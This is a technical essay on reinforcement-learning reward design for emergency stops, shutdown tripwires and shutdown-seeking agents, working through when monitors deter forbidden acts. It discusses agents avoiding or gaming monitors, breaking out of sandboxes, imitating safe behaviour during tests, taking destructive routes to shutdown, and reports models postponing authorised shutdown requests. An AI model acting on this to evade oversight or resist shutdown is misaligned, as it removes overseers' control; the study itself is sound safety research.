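Time limits expose an agent to more varied situations during training, but programs often mistakenly record the cut-off as a true ending. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 per step and could keep walking forever, which is worth 100 when γ is 0.99. A program that makes this mistake records the last step before the cut-off as worth only 1, but records the same situation as worth 100 when it occurs earlier in the run. The robot can't tell the two cases apart, so its estimate settles somewhere between them.

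Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two cases. If the limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. In their example, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or jump into a trap, which gives 1 for the jump and -1 at every later step. The best policy is to jump at the last moment, which an agent without a clock can't learn. A Hopper agent with a clock learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit to gain extra distance. Another, trained without a clock or discounting, learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright.

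If the limit is only a training convenience, the program should add the estimated value of the next situation at the cut-off, as it does at every other step. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper agents this way on runs of 200 steps, and the agents learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. An agent that throws itself forward at the end of each run would fall as soon as the run continued past the limit.

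Treating a cut-off as an ending makes the situations just before it look worse than they are when rewards are positive, and better when rewards are negative, because the remaining penalties seem to disappear. Pardo and colleagues tested a program that learns from stored experience in a maze with a reward of -1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. When the program treated time-outs as endings, storing more experience seriously slowed its learning. They attribute this to time-outs changing in frequency as the agent improves, which makes old data misleading. Once the program stopped treating time-outs as endings, it learned much faster and the amount of stored experience made almost no difference.

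*Learning to Locomote* (2020) found significant improvements from the same correction in simulated walking and running, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach their time limits more often. The paper adds that researchers often overlook this choice or don't document it, although it affects the final policy.

### Emergency stops

The distinction also matters when a person stops a robot during training. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied agents that start with a partly competent policy and improve it using emergency stops. A simulated supervisor presses the stop when the agent behaves unacceptably. The agent receives a reward of -1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, and training also pulls it towards its original policy so that it doesn't forget the task.

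In one experiment on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags, Pronovost and colleagues removed the penalty and set this reward to 0 at every step. The agent should then have kept its original policy, but the program recorded each stop as the end of the run, with no value afterwards. The agent learned to avoid stops even though the designers had not rewarded it for doing so, and its landing success rate collapsed.

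Pronovost and colleagues explain that an agent can't collect any later rewards once a run has ended, and that this outweighed everything else in training. Losing those rewards acts as a penalty only if the agent places a positive value on continuing. It could do so even with the stop's reward set to 0, because the training method adds other terms, including a bonus for varied actions, which may have supplied the positive value.

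They fix this by recording the stop as an interruption. The run still ends, but the program adds the estimated value of the next situation, as if the agent had continued. Suppose this value is 5 and γ is 0.99. A step without a stop is worth 4.95, and a stop with the usual penalty of -1 is worth 3.95, so the stop lowers the value by 1, as the designer intended. If the program treats the stop as a true ending, the step is worth -1 and the effective penalty is 5.95.

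Even when stops are recorded correctly, an agent trained only to avoid them may not learn what to do instead. In another Lunar Lander experiment, the supervisor stopped the craft only when it descended too fast near the ground. Agents trained only to avoid these stops stayed away from the ground and never landed. Agents that also stayed close to their original policy learned to land.

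## Tripwires that use shutdown as a penalty

A tripwire shuts an agent down when a monitor detects forbidden behavior. Shutdown limits the harm, and the threat of it may also keep the agent from trying. Bostrom's tripwires mainly serve to catch dangerous systems, because a test can't deter an agent that doesn't know about it. A tripwire deters an agent only if the agent takes it into account in its predictions. The strength of the deterrent is then the probability of detection times the value the agent loses at shutdown, and that value depends on where the reward range lies.

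### What the agent has to lose

Suppose that γ is 0.9 and ordinary work brings a reward of 0.5 per step, so working forever is worth 5. The agent has one opportunity to commit a forbidden act, which brings 1.0 instead of that step's 0.5. If the monitor detects the act, the agent keeps the 1.0 but the run ends, with a termination value of zero. The act therefore gains the agent 0.5, and shutdown loses it all later rewards, worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If p is the chance of detection, the agent refrains when 4.5p is greater than 0.5, which is when p is above about 0.11.

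Subtracting c from every reward leaves the gain at 0.5, because both the act and the work lose c. The future work is now worth only 4.5 - 9c, so the agent refrains when p exceeds

0.5/(4.5 - 9c).

| Shift c | Loss at shutdown | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | No chance is high enough |
| 0.6 | -0.9 | Detection is an attraction |

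At a shift of 0.45, work still earns the agent 0.05 per step, so it prefers continuing to stopping. But even certain detection doesn't deter it, because it would lose less reward from being shut down than it gains from the act. At shifts above 0.5, shutdown spares the agent a stream of negative rewards, so detection becomes a second reason to commit the act.

A monitor deters the act more easily if it stops the agent before the act brings its reward, because the agent then loses that reward as well. The chance of detection must then exceed 0.5/(5.5 - 10c), which is 0.09 without a shift and 0.5 at a shift of 0.45, where the slower monitor had no effect. Delaying shutdown raises this threshold. Without a shift, the chance of detection must exceed 0.32 if shutdown comes after ten further steps of work, and no chance is high enough if it comes after 21. Detection also can't deter an agent with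 one step of work left after the act, because it has only 0.45 to lose.

The thresholds stay the same if the agent can repeat the act at every step, provided each act has the same independent chance of detection. They change if the agent suspects the monitor is broken. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the monitor never works, and that otherwise the monitor detects half of all violations. The first act then has a 25% chance of detection, more than twice the threshold. But committing the act at every step is worth 10 if the monitor is broken and 1.82 if it works. The average is 5.91, more than the 5 from honest work, so the agent commits the act. If each act had an independent 25% chance of detection, the same policy would be worth only 3.08.

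### Agents with poor prospects

When rewards have both signs, agents under the same tripwire can have very different amounts to lose. Suppose three agents expect an average of 0.5, 0.05 and -0.2 per step from honest work, and a forbidden act would bring each of them 0.5 more than a step of work. The first agent would lose 4.5 from shutdown, so a detection chance above about 0.11 deters it. The second would lose only 0.45, so no chance of detection deters it. The third would gain 1.8 from shutdown, so a more reliable monitor makes violations more attractive to it. If it has no other way to stop, it would even commit a forbidden act that brings 0.5 *less* than work, as long as the chance of detection is above 0.28.

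The tripwire is therefore weakest when an agent's task is going badly, which may be when its designers most need it to work. Keeping all rewards at or above zero stops shutdown from being attractive, but the tripwire can still be weak, since the second agent's rewards could all be positive. A shutdown reward that matched each agent's prospects would even out the differences, but only by changing what shutdown is worth to each agent.

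### Adding a penalty

The direct fix is to subtract a penalty K from the agent's reward when the monitor shuts it down. In the example, the agent then loses 4.5 - 9c + K at shutdown, so setting K to 9c restores the original threshold of 0.11 for any shift c. For a shift of 0.6, the penalty is 5.4.

This works like lowering the end state's reward by c, except that it applies only to endings that the tripwire causes. At a shift of 0.6, honest work is worth -1 and an off-switch without a penalty is still worth 0, so the agent would avoid the tripwire and use the off-switch.

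A penalty can also make up for a weak monitor. If the monitor detects only 1% of violations, the loss at shutdown has to exceed 50, so without a shift K has to exceed 45.5. Adding 5 to every reward raises the loss to 49.5, which is nearly enough, but it also makes every other ending less attractive, including finishing the task. A fixed penalty also helps deter agents with poor prospects. With a K of 5, the thresholds for the three agents above are 0.05, 0.09 and 0.16. The agent with the worst prospects is still the hardest to deter, but a moderately reliable monitor can now deter it.

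Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, worked out how large a penalty has to be in systems without randomness, where failure always brings the penalty. They separate the states from which the agent can avoid failure forever from the doomed states, where failure is only a matter of time. If that time has an upper limit T, the agent stays safe whenever the penalty exceeds

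K* = [R(1 - γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 - γ) + (r₁ - r₀)/γ - V₀] / γᵀ.

Here R is the highest reward in a doomed state, r₁ the highest reward for a step that leads to a doomed state, and r₀ the lowest reward for a step that stays safe. V₀ is the lowest value of any safe state if the agent behaves safely from there on. Each one-point drop in V₀ raises the necessary penalty by 1/γᵀ.

Dividing by γᵀ makes the necessary penalty grow exponentially with the delay. In the running example with a shift of 0.5, honest work yields 0 and the forbidden act yields 0.5. If failure is certain and follows at the next step, T is 0 and the penalty has to exceed 0.56. The threshold rises to 1.59 for a T of 10 and to 108 for a T of 50. A higher discount factor reduces the discounting of a delayed penalty, but it also gives more weight to the negative rewards of future safe steps, so it can raise the necessary penalty.

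Massiani and colleagues use a simulated satellite, which must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, to show how the rewards affect the penalty needed for failure. When the satellite received 1 at its target position and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty was enough. When it was rewarded for being near the right height at any speed, it also received rewards in states where failure was already unavoidable, and the penalty had to be at least 111. When the designers instead penalised high speed and use of the thruster, safe states had negative values and the penalty had to be at least 136, although the reward for a single step was never below -2.

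Massiani and colleagues warn that a penalty larger than necessary can hamper exploration and make the values hard to compute accurately, even though in theory it does no harm to the best safe policy. The smallest sufficient penalty is therefore preferable. They also show that a penalty is a poor tool for allowing occasional violations. In one example, the designer wants the agent to take an unsafe action 10% of the time. The agent always takes it if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every frequency is equally good, so the agent has no incentive to choose 10%.

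### What a large penalty costs

The loss D that deters an agent from the forbidden act also gives it a reason to avoid shutdown by other means. Anything that lowers the chance of shutdown at some step by ten percentage points is worth 0.1 × D to the agent. This is 0.45 when D is 4.5, slightly less than the reward for one step of work, and 5 when D is 50, as much as the reward for all the agent's future work.

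An agent that never intends to do anything forbidden also has this incentive if the monitor raises false alarms. Suppose the monitor wrongly shuts down an honest agent at 1% of steps. With no penalty, honest work is worth 4.59 instead of 5, so the agent would gain 0.41 if the false alarms stopped. With the penalty of 45.5 that a weak monitor needed, honest work is worth only 0.41, so the agent would gain 4.59 if they stopped. If the penalty exceeds 50, honest work has a negative value, and any ending without a penalty is better than working.

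The designer can reduce this incentive by improving detection. To deter an act that gains 0.5, the loss has to exceed 0.5/p, where p is the chance of detection. That is 50 when p is 1% and 1 when p is 50%. However, a monitor that catches more violations may also raise more false alarms, which reduce what an honest agent has to lose. With no penalty and false alarms at 10% of steps, honest work is worth 2.63, and the monitor has to detect 31% of forbidden acts to deter them, up from 11% without false alarms.

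### Ending the run when an agent breaks a constraint

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning routinely use this kind of tripwire during training. *MESA* (2021) assumes that any violation of a safety constraint ends the run at once, and attributes the assumption to earlier work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) defines its class of safe tasks by the same rule. Ending the run discourages violations only if the rewards are set suitably, and researchers have ensured this in several ways.

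Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, use an explicit penalty. They convert a constrained task into an unconstrained one by ending the run at any violation and giving a final reward. They prove that if this reward is low enough, the best policy in the new task is also the best policy that respects the constraints in the original task. Their proof covers deterministic tasks with a fixed time limit. Every violation ends the run, so the proof doesn't consider the chance that a violation goes undetected.

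In maze tests by Sun and colleagues, the agent had to reach a goal without touching lava. It received -0.1 per step until it arrived, then 30 per step, and each run lasted at most 32 steps. An agent that never found the goal could therefore lose 3.2. Without a final penalty, ending the run early by touching the lava would have been better than wandering. Sun and colleagues set the final reward at -10, which made touching the lava worse than wandering. Their agent succeeded in 10 of 10 trials on an easy maze and 8 of 10 on a hard one, while none of the three other methods succeeded in more than 4 trials on the easy maze or 2 on the hard one. In three further tasks, lowering the final reward made agents more cautious, so they committed fewer violations but also earned less reward from the task.

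Ending runs early also limits what an agent can learn, because it sees little beyond the area it can already cross safely. Sun and colleagues therefore gave their agent a memory of recent steps to help it generalise. Some of their tasks allowed some violations per run, but they ended the run at the first one. This worked well in the standard tests, but they point out that it would fail in a task where the agent has to cross a forbidden area once to reach the goal.

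A legged robot may have to respect dozens of constraints, and at the start of training it always breaks some of them. Ending the run at every violation can leave the robot nothing to learn from. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each violation a termination probability that increases with its size, and reduces the reward for that step and all later ones in proportion to that probability. The simulated robot keeps moving, and termination affects only the calculation of the return. The probability can reach 1 for constraints that the robot should never break, such as those on knee collisions, while its maximum for the others rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

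In simulation on flat ground, robots trained with immediate termination earned no reward. Those trained with graded termination earned 683 on average and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A more complicated method for learning under constraints earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. A real four-legged robot trained with graded termination cleared obstacles in 79% of attempts and also exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time.

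Like other methods that cut future rewards, this one needs rewards that are never negative. Chane-Sane and colleagues assume such rewards and don't consider this a real restriction, because a designer can add a constant to any rewards that have a lower limit. But the constant changes how the robot trades speed against compliance. In the running example, a termination probability of 0.09 is enough to deter the forbidden act when the program also cuts that step's reward. If the designer adds 5 to every reward, 0.009 is enough. Chane-Sane and colleagues also mention that even immediate termination can enforce constraints if the constant is large enough, but their experiments suggest that this may not help a robot that violates some constraint at every step.

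### Stopping the act before it happens

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, use a monitor that checks each action before the agent takes it. The monitor estimates how likely the action is to lead to an unsafe state and compares this with the estimate for a backup policy's action. If the agent's action is more likely to do so by more than a set margin, the backup policy takes over. The learning program records the takeover as the end of the run, with a single reward of -1 and zeros afterwards.

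All other rewards lie between 0 and 1, so continuing is never worth less than 0. The agent also never receives the reward for an action the monitor blocks. Any penalty, however small, therefore makes the best policy avoid intervention completely, as long as the agent always has at least one action the monitor allows.

Without that condition, no fixed penalty is enough for every task. Suppose a route gives a reward of 1 per step for ten steps and then leads to a situation where the monitor blocks every action. With γ = 0.9 and a shutdown penalty of 1, the route is still worth 6.16 because the earlier rewards outweigh the discounted penalty, so the agent accepts the shutdown and prefers this route to safe work worth 5.

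The size of the penalty matters again when training is imperfect. Wagener and colleagues prove limits on the agent's risk and its shortfall in reward once the monitor is removed. If the trained policy falls 0.1 short of the best achievable value, a penalty of 1 allows up to 0.1 of additional risk, while a penalty of 10 allows only 0.01. But if a good policy has a 2% chance of triggering the monitor, the larger penalty raises the possible shortfall against that policy from 0.32 to 0.5.

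In one experiment, a simulated running robot had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. A monitor that predicted the height one step ahead prevented every violation during training. Once the researchers removed the monitor, the robot was consistently unsafe. They suspect that the monitor sometimes left the robot with no allowed action, so the robot hadn't learned to avoid those situations. Monitors that planned several steps ahead produced robots that stayed safe on their own.

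### Specifying the condition

Each of these monitors checks something its designers can measure, such as a torque above 3 newton-metres or a square with lava in it. Wagener and colleagues explicitly assume that the designer knows which states are unsafe. A tripwire for a highly capable AI system might have to detect deception or a dangerous level of ability, and neither has a comparable measurement. The designer would have to monitor something measurable instead, and the penalty would then deter the agent from whatever the monitor can detect, which may differ from what the designer meant to forbid.

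Martin and colleagues, citing Bostrom, think the main difficulty with existing tripwire proposals is writing an explicit condition that a sufficiently intelligent agent couldn't subvert, and they doubt that anyone could do it. More capable agents would find more ways to comply with the condition as written while defeating its purpose, and a larger penalty would give them more reason to look for them.

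Their own tentative proposal uses negative rewards to make the agent want to shut itself down, so it has no explicit condition. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) still list it under tripwires in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, reasoning that such a system may destroy itself once it is intelligent enough to work out how.

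## Agents designed to prefer shutdown

A penalty tripwire works only while the agent has something to lose. Martin and colleagues propose the opposite approach, which makes shutdown the best outcome but hard to reach. An agent that prefers being shut down to continuing is called a shutdown-seeking agent. It does useful work while it can't end its run, because that is its best available option, and ends the run once it is capable enough to do so.

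### Three versions of the design

Martin and colleagues use negative rewards instead of an explicit trip condition, and expect the agent to destroy itself rather than improve itself towards superintelligence. Their Theorem 8 doesn't cover what the agent does before it has a guaranteed way to end its run. They warn that such an agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to end its run is a significant design problem.

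In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) make shutdown the agent's only final goal, so the agent values work only as a way to reach it. The designer puts barriers between the agent and shutdown and removes them once the agent has finished its tasks. Each barrier also tests for a dangerous ability. For example, the shutdown button could sit in a safe with a cryptographic lock, so that an agent that learns to break codes uses the skill to switch itself off. For a robot, the button could be behind a locked door. To test for disobedience, the designer could order the agent not to shut itself down.

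Goldstein and Robinson suggest training the agent in an environment with a shutdown button and a large reward for pressing it. This gives the same preferences as a constant negative reward. For example, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 100 for shutdown and 0 for every other step ranks policies in the same order as a reward of -1 per running step with termination worth zero.

Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. One definition is that the agent's use of computing power falls below a set level. They also expect agents that aim to shut down to show less of what they call entrenchment. An agent with the goal of making a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep using resources to check. An agent with the goal of shutting down can be sure that it hasn't succeeded while it is still thinking, and once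 it has shut down it can't check anything.

Conitzer gives the agent two goals, with shutdown first and useful work second. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments), with the off-switch between them. Designers make the outer sandbox as strong as possible but the inner one so weak that any ability that would worry them would let the agent break out of it. To detect unrestricted web access, for example, they could set up a public website that opens the inner sandbox on the first visit. To detect manipulation skills, they could let the agent open it by solving puzzles about what other people believe, which should be easier than manipulating the staff. Because the agent prefers shutdown, it has a reason to trigger this safeguard, whereas an ordinary tripwire has to catch an agent that may be avoiding detection.

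Eric Zhang (2023) independently proposed a similar design in *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*. The title refers to a cartoon character whose ultimate goal is to stop existing. Zhang's agent is allowed to shut itself down once it solves a "tripwire problem", and different problems can detect different abilities. Solving a problem slightly outside its permitted subject would reveal that the agent had begun to think more widely. Another problem could be visible only to an agent that understands its own situation.

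### When the agent gives up work

How capable the agent has to be before it stops depends on its rewards. Suppose a step of work brings a reward of -w, where w is between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the work goes better. A step spent trying to end the run brings -1, because no work gets done, and succeeds with probability p. The value A of trying until an attempt succeeds is then given by

A = -1 + γ(1-p)A, and therefore A = -1/(1-γ(1-p)).

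With γ at 0.99 and w at 0.5, working forever is worth -50. If p is 0.5%, trying to end the run is worth -66.9, so the agent works. If p is 2%, trying is worth -33.6, so it abandons work. The two options are equal when p is about 1.0%. In general, the agent abandons work once p exceeds

(1-γ)(1/w - 1)/γ.

This threshold falls as the discount factor rises, because the agent gives more weight to the future penalties that shutdown would prevent. When the reward for work is -0.5 per step, the threshold is 11% at γ = 0.9 and 0.1% at γ = 0.999.

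The threshold rises as the agent does better at its work. With γ at 0.99, it is 0.11% for an agent that earns -0.9 per step and 19% for one that earns -0.05. The most successful agent is the least inclined to stop, a serious weakness in a device meant to catch capable agents. For example, an upgrade might improve an agent's work from -0.5 to -0.05 per step and raise its chance of escape from 0.5% to 10% per attempt, but the agent would still prefer to work.

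The agent may also reject an escape that is certain to succeed if it takes too long. If escaping takes k steps at -1 each, the agent escapes only when 1-γᵏ is less than w. An agent that receives -0.5 per step from work will accept an escape of up to 68 steps, while one that receives -0.05 will accept at most 5.

In Goldstein and Robinson's version, work brings no reward of its own, so what matters is how soon it leads to shutdown. If finishing the task takes n steps, the agent tries to break through the barriers instead once its chance of success per step exceeds

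(1-γ)γⁿ⁻¹/(1-γⁿ).

With γ at 0.99, this is 9.6% for a task of 10 steps, 0.58% for 100 steps, and less than one in two million for 1,000 steps. Goldstein and Robinson want doing the task to be the easiest way for the agent to get shut down, but for long tasks this would require almost perfect barriers against the other ways.

### The top of the reward range

Theorem 8 requires strictly negative rewards because an agent that can earn 0 forever is indifferent between continuing and ending its run. This indifference matters most for very capable agents, which are the most likely to earn the maximum reward, either by doing the task perfectly or by tampering with how their work is measured.

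If shutting down also earns a negative reward, making every other reward slightly negative isn't enough to make the agent prefer shutdown. Suppose using the off-switch earns -1 and always ends the run. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an agent that earns -0.005 per step expects a discounted total of -0.5 from working forever, so it keeps working. It would use the off-switch only if its work earned less than -0.01 per step.

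The designer can close this gap with a further shift. Subtracting b from every running reward, including the reward for attempts to escape, changes the threshold to

(1-γ)(1-w)/(γ(w+b)).

The table gives the chance of success above which the agent abandons work when γ is 0.99.

| Reward per step of work before the shift | No further shift | All running rewards lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| -0.9 | 0.11% | 0.05% |
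| -0.5 | 1.0% | 0.34% |
| -0.2 | 4.0% | 0.67% |
| -0.05 | 19% | 0.91% |
| 0 | No chance is high enough | 1.0% |

After the shift, even an agent that works flawlessly will abandon its work for a 2% chance of ending its run. But the shift also lowers the threshold for every other agent, so keeping an ordinary agent working requires stronger barriers. As b grows, all the thresholds approach zero. The agent then behaves as if shutdown had absolute priority, and works only when it has no chance of ending its run.

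*Reward Fuse*, a short online proposal, would keep the ordinary rewards until a tripwire confirms that something has gone wrong, then make shutdown the action with the highest reward. The agent's incentive to set off the tripwire depends on how the designer sets these rewards. Suppose ordinary work brings 0.5 per step, for a value of 50. If shutdown brings 100 after the tripwire fires, the agent gains by setting it off. If, after the tripwire fires, every running step instead brings -1 and shutdown brings 0, the agent avoids setting it off but shuts itself down if it fires anyway.

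### Conitzer's theorem

Conitzer sketches a proof that a shutdown goal could keep developers from ever building a dangerous system. The argument describes each system by a list of scores, one for each capability, such as hacking or persuasion. One list is lower than another if every score in it is lower. Conitzer assumes that for every dangerous list c there is a lower list a that meets four conditions:

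- (a) Any system with the scores in a, or higher ones, can break out of the inner sandbox.
- (b) Developers will at some point try a system whose scores lie between a and c, and will finish evaluating it before they try stronger ones.
- (c) That system will immediately break out and press the button.
- (d) Developers will then immediately stop building stronger systems.

According to Informal Theorem 1, developers will never create a system with dangerous scores. Before building one, they would have tested a weaker system that was able to break out. That system would have pressed the button, and the developers would have stopped there.

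Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and presents the proof to show how hard it would be to make a foolproof arrangement. Condition (a) requires designers to anticipate every dangerous capability and provide a way out for each. It also fails for some specialized systems, such as one that is excellent at hacking but has the lowest possible score for persuasion, because no list can be lower on every score. Counting a list as lower when at least one score is lower and none is higher would fix this.

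Condition (b) rules out sudden jumps in capability. Developers get no warning if a single training run takes them from a system that can't escape to one that is already dangerous. Zhang proposes raising capabilities in small steps, so that an agent can shut itself down before it can do anything worse. But Goldstein and Robinson want escape to require a large leap in ability, because otherwise useful agents would quit before doing their tasks. Making escape harder keeps agents at work for longer but narrows the capability gap between the first system that can escape and the first dangerous one. Zhang concedes that there may be no suitable level of difficulty, because any problem might be either easy enough for every useful system to solve or too hard for any system that is still safe.

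Condition (c) can fail even if the agent maximises the rewards its designers chose. An agent with a 10% chance of escaping per attempt won't try if its work earns -0.05 per step and γ is 0.99. To meet the condition, the designers have to choose the rewards and the difficulty of escape together, so that every agent they test prefers escape to the best work it can do.

Condition (d) depends on what developers do after a system shuts itself down. They may be tempted to restart it behind a stronger inner sandbox. Conitzer thinks this could be reasonable if they first study what happened and learn something that justifies going on. If they only make escape harder each time, perhaps because they are racing competitors, the failsafe loses its purpose.

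Conitzer also considers a weaker claim, that adding a shutdown goal to other safety measures does no harm. This isn't true in general, because a system more powerful than its developers intended might benefit people, and shutting it down would lose that benefit. Proving the claim requires assuming that people want every system with worrying capabilities shut down. An incomplete set of exits can still help, because a system may develop a dangerous capability its designers anticipated, and shut itself down, before it develops one they overlooked.

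### Lost time and sudden departures

A shutdown-seeking agent may spend its time looking for a way to get shut down instead of working. Conitzer accepts that today's language models might do this if developers applied the idea straightforwardly. But it should be possible to set things up so that the agent does best by searching briefly, then giving up and working for a long time.

The earlier calculation supports this reply. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that a way out exists, and that if it does, each attempt has a 10% chance of success. Each failure makes a way out seem less likely. With γ at 0.99, an agent that earns -0.1 per step from work never tries, one that earns -0.5 gives up after 21 failures, and one that earns -0.9 gives up after 43. The search is therefore short, although the agents that are worst at their work waste the most time on it.

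Even a small loss of time could lead companies to reject the design. Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking agents to test the development process for safety, then switching to agents with other goals for commercial use. The released product stays fully useful but no longer has a tripwire.

The opposite problem arises if the agent works well for years. People might come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival, before it finds a way out. Conitzer suggests that they could return to slightly less capable systems if the sudden loss had not already done too much damage. But if the agent escaped because of a widely published discovery, the older systems might be able to use it too. Conitzer therefore recommends puzzles that a system either solves right away or never solves. Such puzzles would also shorten the search, since the agent would give up after one failure.

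An agent can also start trying to leave without becoming more capable. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and work earns the agent -0.1 per step. It keeps working because leaving is worth attempting only if the chance of success is above 9.1%. If the task becomes harder and the reward for work falls to -0.5 per step, that threshold drops to 1.0% and the agent tries to leave. People could therefore lose its help just when their problem gets worse.

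A reader of Zhang's post suggested that a clever agent might refuse to work at all. An agent whose existence has negative value does better if it is never run, and refusing to work gives designers less reason to build agents like it. Zhang replied that designers might give the agent a positive value for having been created. For example, a reward of 100 on the first step would outweigh work worth -50. The agent receives this reward whatever it does later, so its preference for shutdown stays the same. Another reader objected on moral grounds to creating a mind that wishes not to exist, and Zhang added the possibility of suffering to the post's list of problems.

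### Agents that learn another goal

All these calculations assume that the agent maximises the rewards its designers chose. In goal misgeneralisation, a trained agent learns a different goal that fits its training equally well. Goldstein and Robinson give the example of an agent trained to make a thousand paperclips that instead learns to make as many as it can.

Even if training gives the agent the rewarded goal, the reward may be wrong. An agent rewarded for pressing a shutdown button may value the press itself, which gives it a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson point to a possible solution in Martin and colleagues' negative rewards, under which pressing a disconnected button gains nothing. But this changes only the reward, and if every training run ends with a button press, the agent could still learn to value the press.

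Goldstein posted a draft of the paper on LessWrong in May 2023, and a reader doubted that this kind of training would carry over to other settings. A general-purpose model learns from many environments. If only one rewards a shutdown button, the model can learn to seek the button only there. Goldstein accepted that training in a simple environment was not enough, but argued that designers can give agents built on language models a goal in plain English. The reader answered that the underlying model has learned in much the same way as other trained agents, so stating the goal in English doesn't make it safer. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that the program around the model matters more because it stores the agent's beliefs and goals as text and uses the model to plan.

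Conitzer also worries that a system trained to complete every objective it receives may put off shutdown until its work is done, even if developers tell it to shut down first and treat work as second best. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found behaviour of this kind in current models. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of programming and computer tasks, and gave the models a way to check that a request came from an authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest failure rate for a single model on one set was 11.7%.

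Some models checked a shutdown request, received confirmation and still didn't stop. In recorded sessions with software developers, 61% of the failures to stop followed a successful check. In one test, the model Kimi K3 confirmed a request but postponed shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted a fix it had finished. In about 18% of the failures in the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing, so not every failure shows a preference for finishing.

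These models did not have shutdown as their own goal, so the results don't show how a shutdown-seeking agent would behave. The results do support Conitzer's worry that a habit of finishing tasks can override an explicit instruction to stop. But a few failures need not defeat the safety valve, because if developers run the same system many times in a secure setting, a single press of the button is enough to warn them.

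In the comments on Zhang's post, Zhang and a reader debated whether shutdown is an easier goal to instil than a useful task. The reader argued that designers who could make an agent want only to shut down could use the same tools to make it want to do the task safely. Zhang replied that shutdown is probably an unusually simple goal, and that the agent would end its run before it had time to generalise far. The reader answered that the goal becomes less simple as designers add conditions, such as leaving the rest of the world alone and still caring about the task.

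Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe how training could make a shutdown-seeking agent stay on. People comparing segments of behaviour often choose one because it leads towards something good, but a program that learns rewards from their choices may treat that progress as good in itself. If people want the agent to shut down, the agent may then learn to value steps towards shutdown and keep taking them without ever shutting down.

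A small error of this kind can keep the agent from ever shutting down. Suppose that pressing the button gives a reward of 100 and ends the run, and that the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the learned reward also gives 2 for each step spent beside the button, standing there forever is worth 200, so the agent never presses it. Any reward above 1 per step, which is 1% of the shutdown reward, has this effect.

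Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result for a small task that never ends. The agent has to pass through a middle state, with a reward of -1, to reach a goal with a large reward. It then waits a long time before it can try again. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the waiting state at each step. The best policy then averages a reward of 0.97 per step. If the learned reward wrongly assigns 5 to the middle state, the agent stays there and its true reward is -1 per step, the worst possible average.

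One example is an agent trained on the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. It had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely because it could keep collecting reward there, whereas completing the level would have ended the game. A shutdown goal is like completing the level in that the agent can reach it only once.

Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026), a blog post that proposes the design again, suggests checking the agent's goal by giving it a chance to end its run. This test would expose an agent that stays near the button without pressing it. It is also harder to fake than a test of good behavior, because an agent with another goal has to give up its run to pass. But such an agent loses little by passing if it expects its developers to switch it back on. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that their design doesn't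 prevent a dangerous agent from imitating a safe one during tests, or an agent's goal from changing after it has passed. An agent that has learned to press the button only in its training environment will also pass every test held there.

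## How a shutdown-seeking agent might bring about its end

When termination is worth zero and every running step brings a negative reward, an agent gains by ending its run. Termination is worth the same whether the agent presses an off-switch or wrecks the building that houses the computer. The rewards determine when the agent prefers stopping to working, but they give it no reason to choose a harmless way to stop.

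### Harm on the way

Consider an agent with a discount factor γ of 0.99 that receives -0.5 for each step of work and -1 for each attempt to end the run. A harmless method that succeeds in 2% of attempts has an expected return of -33.6. A method that destroys the building but succeeds in 5% of attempts has an expected return of -16.8, so the agent prefers the destructive method. The damage doesn't affect either figure because its consequences come after the agent's last reward. Any agent whose only goal is to be shut down has this problem, whatever reward the designer assigns to shutdown.

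The designer could subtract a penalty on the last step if the method is harmful. Here a penalty above about 20 makes the agent choose the harmless method. But the penalty covers only harm that the designer has defined and can predict before the run ends. In *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper on agents that accept correction, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues expect that a penalty for deception would lead an agent to search for forms of deception that the definition misses. The same reasoning applies to penalties for harm.

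Conitzer proposes making the off-switch between the two sandboxes simple, fast and reliable, so that harmful methods are pointless. If a press takes one step and works 99% of the time, using the switch is worth -1.01. No other method that takes at least one step can be worth more than -1, so a harm penalty of just over 0.01 is enough. This works only if the agent can reach the switch. An agent still inside the inner sandbox may gain from a harmful method, or from gathering power so that it can shut down later.

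Conitzer also wants shutdown to be quick, because an agent could make major changes to the world while preparing for it. Negative rewards discourage delay, but an agent may still delay to reduce the risk of failure. Suppose the agent gets one attempt, with a 90% chance of success, and must work forever if it fails. Preparing until the chance is 99% is worthwhile if it takes at most 4 steps when γ is 0.99, or at most 46 when γ is 0.999. If the agent can try again after a failure, even one step of preparation isn't worthwhile.

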